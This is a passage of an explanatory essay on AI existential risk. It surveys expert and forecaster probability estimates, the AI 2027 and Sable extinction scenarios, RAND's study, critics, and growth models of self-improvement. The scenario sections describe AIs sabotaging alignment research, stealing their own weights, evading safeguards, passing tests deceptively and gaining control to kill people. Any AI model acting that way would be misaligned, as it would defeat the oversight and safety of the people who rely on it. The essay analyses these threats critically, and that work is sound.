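Both methods multiply the chances of things going wrong, so a consistent person would get the same answer from either if the question were the same. Real people's answers depend more on which outcome they have to justify. Suppose a cautious reader gives 30 per cent to any claim about the future that seems unproven. Six claims that lead to disaster then give a risk of 0.07 per cent (0.3⁶). Four survival stories, each with a 70 per cent chance of failing, give a risk of 24 per cent (0.7⁴). The reader has no more evidence in the second case, but now has to be convinced of safety rather than danger.

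The estimates also cover different periods and causes. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues stress, in a reply to Rory Svarc, that they are considering failures over thousands of years. A constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 0.4 per cent between 2026 and 2070, but to about 26 per cent over 3,000 years. Carlsmith also counted only catastrophes caused by AI that seeks power, while the survival stories have to cover every way powerful AI might destroy humanity.

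### What AI researchers answered in 2023

A survey can at least show whether such estimates are unusual among people who know the technology. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked how likely AI was to end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", giving each person one of three versions of the question at random.

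| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The first and second rows can't both be right, because a disaster caused by uncontrollable AI is only one kind of disaster caused by AI advances. The gap between the means is larger than chance would normally produce, and the two questions also had medians of 5 and 10 per cent in 2022. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to picture.

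The answers also vary very widely around the medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers to the first version ran from 0 to 70 per cent. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up to three times the median.

Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. If people with such views had been more likely to respond, they would have raised the estimates. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which led the survey, gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it, and researchers who had thought "a little"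 or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5 per cent.

That last result also weakens the number, because it means that many people gave it without having thought much about the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. According to the FAQ, people unused to probabilities may also write "5 per cent" when they mean something far less likely.

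In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked 299 researchers about the intelligence explosion, the argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that the argument was about as likely to be broadly right as not. They also asked what would happen within two years of AI that can do all human work. The median probability was 20 per cent for explosive progress and 10 per cent for AI vastly better than humans. The shorter period explains part of the drop, but the answers still suggest that researchers find the argument more plausible in general than when they have to put a date on it.

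### Experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave participants four months to debate their forecasts, whereas survey respondents answer alone in a few minutes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Hadshar writes that the 169 participants went through four stages of discussion and had incentives both to be accurate and to explain their forecasts persuasively.

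The AI experts and superforecasters did not agree in the end. The institute asked how likely it was that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI expert put the chance at 12 per cent, and the median superforecaster at about 2 per cent. Kauk notes that the two groups' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by roughly a factor of ten.

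The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group of 22 people with stronger disagreements to work on the dispute. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports their estimates. The concerned side, all experts, put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. "Existential catastrophe" included a collapse of civilisation from which people would never recover.

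Neither group is an obvious authority. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Experts know more about the technology, but some chose their field because they were already worried. One of the tournament's questions about AI was settled in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. This is a reason to distrust their low estimates of AI's abilities, but it has less bearing on whether a very capable AI would kill people.

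### The newest forecasts

The institute now regularly puts new questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. They concern "artificial general intelligence", defined as an affordable system that outperforms a very good professional (better than 90 per cent of colleagues) in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens,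 the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because the 2050 date applies only if the panel does agree, these experts gave roughly a 40 per cent chance (half of 80 per cent) of agreement by 2050, not 50 per cent.

Forecasts can go out of date quickly. In the same round, forecasters estimated how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert estimate was 3.4 hours, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

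In the next round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked panellists to estimate the chance that AI would directly cause a disaster in which more than 10 per cent of people die within five years. They gave one estimate for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another for a world where it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers.

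| Disaster occurs by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Each column assumes a certain speed of AI progress, so neither is a forecast of what will happen. Panellists explained the difference mainly by time, since governments and society have less chance to adapt the faster AI improves. Some thought smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before anything on this scale could happen.

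Even the 10 per cent is not a probability of extinction, because a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. The same experts gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Depending on which event they called an "AI catastrophe", headline writers could report 62, 5 or 1 per cent for the same year from the same experts.

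Interviews give less precise answers but more of the reasoning behind them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies.

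This doesn't mean that 20 of the 25 expect extinction. They most often worried that a few people or companies would gain too much power, and that AI would advance rapidly out of public view. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding or AI research for their own use. The sample also wasn't random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are evidence that many specialists take the first claim of the extinction argument seriously, but weaker evidence of how common that view is.

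### What p(doom) can and cannot show

Estimates from well-known people are not directly comparable because they cover different outcomes, periods and conditions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include much milder outcomes. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10 per cent for extinction within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a remark in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent, with no time limit. It also includes a figure from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.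 Someone who expects regulation could agree with Williams and still have a much lower p(doom).

Nobody can test these estimates against a record of repeated outcomes, as they can with weather forecasts. If it rains on about ten of every hundred days for which a forecaster gave a 10 per cent chance of rain, the forecaster is doing well. Human extinction can happen only once, and it would leave nobody to compare the estimates with the outcome. Survival would be only weak evidence about whose estimate was better. If people are still here in 2100, a sceptic who gave catastrophe a 0.12 per cent chance will have given survival 99.88 per cent, and a worried expert who gave catastrophe 20 per cent will have given survival 80 per cent, so the result would favour the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.25.

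Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a slightly altered version of the 2023 survey's first question. The average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, but AI had also advanced since the earlier survey, and the altered question asked about unimpeded AI development.

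Published estimates can also influence later ones. In November 2026 Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than among the human researchers. The models were trained on much of the same text, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

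Even careful forecasters can misdescribe what they have measured. LEAP panellists sometimes predict what other panellists will agree on, as in the question about general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers noticed that it presented one such result as an ordinary probability.

The estimates still have some use. AI Impacts points out that thousands of answers disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, even if they never write it down. But a p(doom) of 10 per cent is not a measurement of the danger. Inside AI companies, according to Axios, it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while other people hear it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash. Either meaning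 is a reason for alarm, because people would not normally accept that much uncertainty about whether a plane was safe.

Averaging the estimates would not remove the disagreement behind them. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all LEAP's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. In the study with 22 participants, the two sides looked for "cruxes", questions about the near future whose answers should change their long-term forecasts. Someone whose estimate is 20 per cent and someone whose estimate is 0.12 per cent can agree now on what each expects to see by 2030, instead of waiting until 2100 to find out who was right.

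## From loss of control to extinction: scenarios and critics, 2025 and 2026

Someone who expects AI to take control still has to explain why everyone would then die. In the *Terminator* films, the killing happens through a nuclear war and decades of fighting with robots. Early papers on AI risk often covered the step from control to extinction in a few sentences. In 2025, a web scenario and a popular book each used a story to describe that step in more detail.

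### Two invented stories

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2027 its AI is close to automating programming, and China steals a copy. OpenBrain's AI then takes over the research and goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. One version, Agent-4, develops goals that conflict with OpenBrain's. Staff see signs that it is sabotaging alignment research, someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

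The story has two endings. In the "race" ending the committee carries on, because China is only months behind. Agent-4 never tries to escape. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that the leading companies own most of the powerful chips, so a runaway copy would improve more slowly than the AIs still inside and might be caught. By staying, Agent-4 can build a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. The company and then the government come to rely on these systems because they give better advice than people do. In 2028 and 2029 robots build factories that make more robots. In 2030, once the machines can keep themselves running, the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending the company slows down, switches to a safer design and aligns its AI.

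Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present techniques, everyone will die. Three chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable, which Kraus (2025) outlines in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Sable gets round its safeguards, steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a superintelligence only after that, then invents microscopic machines that copy themselves and wipes out humanity by covering the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

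The two plots unfold in nearly opposite order. Agent-4's line becomes superintelligent inside the company and then takes power through its customers, while Sable escapes first and becomes superintelligent later.

### What the stories can prove

Kokotajlo and his co-authors said their goal was "predictive accuracy". Lifland says that on the large questions, such as timing and misalignment, they wrote what they thought most likely, then filled in details they knew were improbable. For example, they had to give the AI a final goal, and chose one in which it wants things like resources and power for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving that goal a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. They also couldn't pick the most likely event for every month, because the result would be too calm. If something dramatic has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, each month will most likely pass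 without it, but the chance of it happening at least once in three years is about 67 per cent (1 − 0.97³⁶).

The team tried to write a happier ending in which people slow down for long enough to solve alignment even if it turns out to be very hard, but they could not make the international politics believable. In the happier ending they published, a few months' delay happens to be enough. Lifland agrees that the people in it are luckier than they should expect to be.

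Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, don't present the Sable story as a prediction. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says that a few plausible choices in a row make any particular path unlikely. They argue that an outcome can still be easier to predict than the route to it, just as a beginner playing a chess champion can foresee losing but not the moves.

The chess comparison works because everyone knows that the champion is stronger and is trying to win. With AI, both points are disputed, and stories cannot settle them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, objects that nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is fiction, where a reader would expect evidence. Yudkowsky's 2007 warning about generalising from fictional evidence applies to Sable as well as to Skynet.

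Kraus finds the people in the story less believable than the machine. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time the story begins, yet its makers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it without question, and nobody suspects an AI when the plague arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says it would take a separate book to assess that claim.

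A real AI has since helped to produce mathematics like Sable's. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which independent mathematicians verified the next day. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), called the problem the warning sign that people had most often named in advance. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including building better AI. The proof makes Sable's abilities look less fanciful. It also supports Kraus's complaint, because people were already arguing loudly in public about the danger of AI when the proof appeared, though that argument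 may not lead to effective action.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The year in the title *AI 2027* was never a firm forecast. When Kokotajlo began work on it, his median date for artificial general intelligence was 2027, meaning he saw an even chance of it arriving by then. By publication the median had moved to 2028, though the team still thought 2027 one of the most likely single years. A year can be the most likely one even when most of the probability is spread across later years. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, says that several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median.

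The forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, but they do not all concern the same milestone.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | Kokotajlo's median 2028, Lifland's 2031 |
| January 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | Kokotajlo's median December 2030, Lifland's January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
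| August 2026 | AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers | Kokotajlo gives an even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | All the forecasters think it likely in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down |

In February 2026 *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that progress on measurable points had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Two months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates earlier because programming agents had improved faster than they expected. The largest jump came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It calculated that the world was five months ahead of the scenario, based on an estimate by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's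 research.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance by November. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors. Forecasts that shift by years in both directions within ten months are too unstable for anyone to plan around a single date. Before the scenario was published, forecasters at FutureSearch had argued that research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention would make progress slower than the scenario predicted. A year later, they found many of its specific predictions "scarily close" to what had happened.

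All of these dates concern the first two claims of the extinction argument, automated research and rapid improvement. Lifland and his co-authors are much less sure of the last claim, that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, than the scenario's race ending suggests. He puts the chance below 50 per cent, and says many of them put it close to 50 per cent when they wrote the scenario.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

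RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked a sceptical scientist, engineer and mathematician to study whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes their 2025 study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to refute it by examining whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They did not examine whether it would try.

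The nuclear war scenario did not refute the hypothesis. The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to hit everyone or to poison all the farmland, and the team expected some people to survive the nuclear winter. The team judged a deliberately engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, even though a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places, perhaps near the poles, but a deliberate and far stronger change to the atmosphere might not.

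The team tried to show that there was no route to extinction, but could not rule out two of the three it examined. It also concluded that each would be immensely hard to carry out and that none could happen by accident. An AI would need four things, all of which it has in the two stories from 2025.

| What RAND says an AI would need | *AI 2027*, race ending | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| An objective that involves extinction | It wants power and resources, and people are in the way | It has strange goals in which people have no part |
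| Control of the necessary physical systems | Governments hand over industrial zones and robots | It gets into laboratories, then builds its own machines |
| Human help, and secrecy | Officials trust its advice | Investigators blame human hackers |
| The ability to carry on without people | Robots build factories and power plants | Its machines copy themselves |

Kraus treats each item on such a list as a chance to stop the AI. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI systems could watch more capable ones for signs of plotting. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may also be billions of other competent AI agents that could help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, so the agents might cooperate with each other and leave people out. They also doubt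 that methods tested on weaker systems would carry over. People can safely test an AI only while it can't kill them, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare its good behaviour at that stage to a spacecraft's success in trials on Earth before it flies to Mars. Kraus replies that this assumes a sudden jump in ability. If AI improves in small steps, each generation can help make the next one safer.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, objects to RAND's question itself. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 people in the country. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

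This is a good objection to RAND's reliance on remote survivors, who are much safer from a single disaster than from a ruler with centuries to look for them. The Observatory also says that nobody can list in advance everything a superintelligence might try. That may be true, but it would still be true if RAND had ruled out every route, so this doesn't show that extinction is likely.

In a failure-mode analysis published in October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki describe a typical path to extinction as a sequence: a hazard has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails too. Blocking an essential transition reduces the risk from that path. This sequence helps to place the disagreement. RAND concentrated on its end, when scattered survivors would have to recover, while the Rotterdam example is about the middle,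 where resistance collapses long before most people are dead.

Sienicki and Sienicki also define a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

If AI's capabilities grow faster than the means of control, the gap G rises. A rising gap doesn't prove that control is failing, because the safeguards may have been stronger than needed. A constant gap may already be unsafe. There is also no common unit for measuring capabilities and control. The formula helps organise questions, and the analysis deliberately gives no probability of extinction.

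### Why would it bother?

An AI that can kill everyone still needs a reason to do so. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives two. People occupy and use resources that the AI could put towards its own goals, and people who have built one superintelligence might build another that could challenge it. The second reason is strong only while people can still build a rival, and an AI that already runs the chip factories could stop them without killing anybody.

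The argument about resources depends on how much an AI would have to give up to keep people alive. Lifland thinks it would be very little. If the AI is about to expand into space, sparing humanity, perhaps by moving everyone to one corner of the planet, would only slightly slow its industry. Even a tiny amount of concern for people might be enough for the AI to spare them, but an AI with no concern at all would have no reason to accept even a slight delay. The outcome may therefore depend on whether training leaves some concern for people in an otherwise badly misaligned system, and no experiment has settled that.

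RAND's condition that the AI must aim at extinction is also stricter than Yudkowsky and Soares would accept. Sable's goals don't have to mention killing people. People die because Sable turns the planet to other uses, much as builders destroy an ants' nest without setting out to kill ants. RAND's finding that extinction could not happen by accident makes sense for an economy run by people, but it is less secure for one run by machines that don't need food or breathable air.

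### Losing influence without an attack

People could also lose control without any AI planning to take it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes cheaper and better in these roles, that need weakens. A company that stays loyal to its human managers loses business to one that replaces them with AI, and a country that holds back on AI fears falling behind its neighbours. States funded by oil can already ignore their citizens more easily than states funded by income tax, and a government funded by automated industry could do the same.

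Sienicki and Sienicki warn against seeing this outcome whenever people delegate a task to AI. A city that lets an AI run its water supply has not lost control if it can still inspect, overrule and replace the AI. The loss becomes existential only if people cannot realistically take back their authority.

Extinction would take a further step. Automated industry might slowly make the environment unfit for people, with nobody left who has both a reason and the power to stop it. People who own nothing and whose work has no value might be unable to buy food or land. Or the AI systems in charge might later decide that people are in the way, which again raises the question of motive.

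Samuel Butler took comfort in 1863 from the thought that machines would keep people as people keep horses. *But why would the AI kill us?* uses horses as a warning, because their number fell dramatically once machines replaced them. Horses did not die out, though, because many people are fond of them and can afford to keep them. The comparison suggests that humans would become far fewer and wholly dependent, which would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. A slow decline would also give people more time to notice it while they still had votes and property to defend themselves with.

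### El Louadi's case from the record

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis rejects the whole chain, arguing that none of it has happened. He compared *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book with the record up to November 2025 and found no AI that had kept improving itself without people. Self-improvement experiments made small gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and human researchers had devised every major design advance. Progress followed smooth curves as companies bought more computing power. Annual spending on research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6.

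He also found no sign of a machine with plans of its own. Chatbots invent facts because they complete patterns too confidently. They also flatter their users, which he thinks suggests too much deference rather than a wish for power. He concludes that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already visible, above all lost jobs and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

Later evidence has overturned his finding that AI progress shows no acceleration. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the increase. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, another sceptical article from 2025, said that language models no longer showed the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023, a claim that is now equally outdated. The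 MMLU figures were weak evidence even at the time, because scores on the test can't exceed 100 per cent and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, however fast they are improving at other things.

El Louadi's central finding has held up better. Lifland and colleagues still place the fully automated researcher in the future, so there is still no example of sustained self-improvement without people. But sixty years without an intelligence explosion are weaker evidence than El Louadi supposes. Good predicted one only after machines could do the work of designing machines, and for nearly all of those years they plainly couldn't. El Louadi's claim that models show no strategic behaviour was already disputable when he made it, since Vermeer, a fellow sceptic, had noted that developers had observed a capacity for scheming and deception. El Louadi also says that measured rates of catastrophic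 failure have fallen by orders of magnitude every year, but gives no figures.

He also attributes more certainty to *AI 2027* than its authors had. The scenario does address his main worry. In its happier ending, a small committee of officials and executives controls a superintelligence, and *AI 2027* warns that such a group could seize total power. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no distraction effect on individual readers.

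### Do institutions set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave critics a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguished between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products and getting those products adopted, and argued that adoption is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to rearrange buildings and retrain workers. On this view, AI would gain control over hospitals, armies or power grids just as gradually, and an AI that misread its instructions badly enough to threaten humanity would fail in some minor job long before anyone trusted it with an important one.

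They now allow for much faster progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They still expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They call the resilience of society the most neglected defence.

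*AI 2027* contains a reply to the argument about adoption. An AI company can use its own systems for research as soon as they are ready, without waiting for hospitals or armies to adopt them, so the intelligence explosion could be over before most institutions have changed at all. The governments in the story then adopt AI quickly because each fears the other. Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reply to the argument about trust. An AI that was waiting for the right moment to turn on people would pass every minor test on purpose, so Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning is less convincing for a deceptive machine than for a clumsy one.

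Even the race ending of "AI 2027" leaves about two years between superintelligence and the deaths, because the AI has to build factories first. If real institutions kept the power to refuse it land, electricity and robots during that time, its plan would fail. "AI 2027" treats the outcome as decided by the end of 2027, when people already rely on the AI too much to refuse.

The two sides also read the Riemann proof differently. A mathematical proof is about as easy to check as any work can be, so success there fits the "chasm" that Kapoor and his co-authors describe. Yudkowsky fears that improving AI is also a checkable task. Parts of it are, such as making a training program run faster, but choosing which research direction will produce results in two years is not. If AI stays poor at such choices, people will remain necessary to the process for longer than in either story from 2025.

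## When would self-improvement run away? Growth models to 2026

AI that helps build better AI creates a feedback loop, but the loop can die out as well as run away. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". Bostrom's 2014 equation left the growth law open because nobody could measure recalcitrance. Economists and computer scientists have since borrowed models of ordinary research, for which there are decades of data.

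### One equation, three kinds of growth

Many of these models come down to a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability or efficiency of AI, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r determines how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. When A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^r, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase in A, so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

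| r | Length of the first four doublings, in years | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Exponential |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Infinite after two years |

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. On a graph, the curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote or a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to become infinitely capable. The equation could still describe a long stretch of the rise, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until they run out of food.

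### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of how research produces new technology, which can be written for AI as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets how productive that labour is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve by about a quarter.

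With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

The result can change once AI does the research. The amount of AI labour is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

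If C stays fixed, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra AI researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the first doubling takes a year. Then r is 1.2, and each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last. Ten doublings take 5.8 years, and the asymptote comes after 7.7 years. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, and ten doublings take about 20 years. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation does not guarantee the explosion that Good expected.

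Ord points out that, because A measures efficiency, this is a model of a labour explosion, in which the number of artificial researchers rises sharply but none of them becomes more intelligent. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Estimates from past research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply this reasoning to AI research. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They define r differently, as λ divided by β, but both versions pass 1 at the same point. With their definition, r would be 1.5 and 0.75 in the two worked examples.

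They rely on a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated this ratio from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. If software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months and AI takes over all the research, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

A λ of 1.40 is odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is the opposite of what duplicated effort would do, and λ can't exceed 1 in Ord's version of the model. If λ is set to 1 and the ratio stays the same, β is 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. Progress still accelerates, but the timing depends on more than the ratio.

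The ratio is also uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range extends below 1, where progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers, which is a crude measure. Computing power also grew quickly over the period, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have needed bigger machines. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out post-training and the advantage of having cleverer researchers rather than more of them.

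Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches top researchers at today's running costs, a single company's chips could run the equivalent of at least two million of them. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The usual models assume that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is.

Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, and some steps must wait for others. Only a limited number of researchers can usefully work at once, though better tools, such as Anthropic's software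 for coordinating teams of AI agents, can raise the limit.

Trammell's model therefore includes how fast this limit rises. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than the technology, the explosion happens later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may give a higher but steady growth rate. Hardly anyone has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, to see when the extra agents start repeating each other's work.

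### The length of a cycle

An equation like dA/dt = kA^r also assumes that every tiny improvement instantly speeds up the next one. Real AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a new version before it can help with the one after. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. He compares the process to the squeal when a microphone is too close to a loudspeaker. The volume rises in steps, one each time the sound crosses the room, but these steps are too short to hear, while in AI they can last for months.

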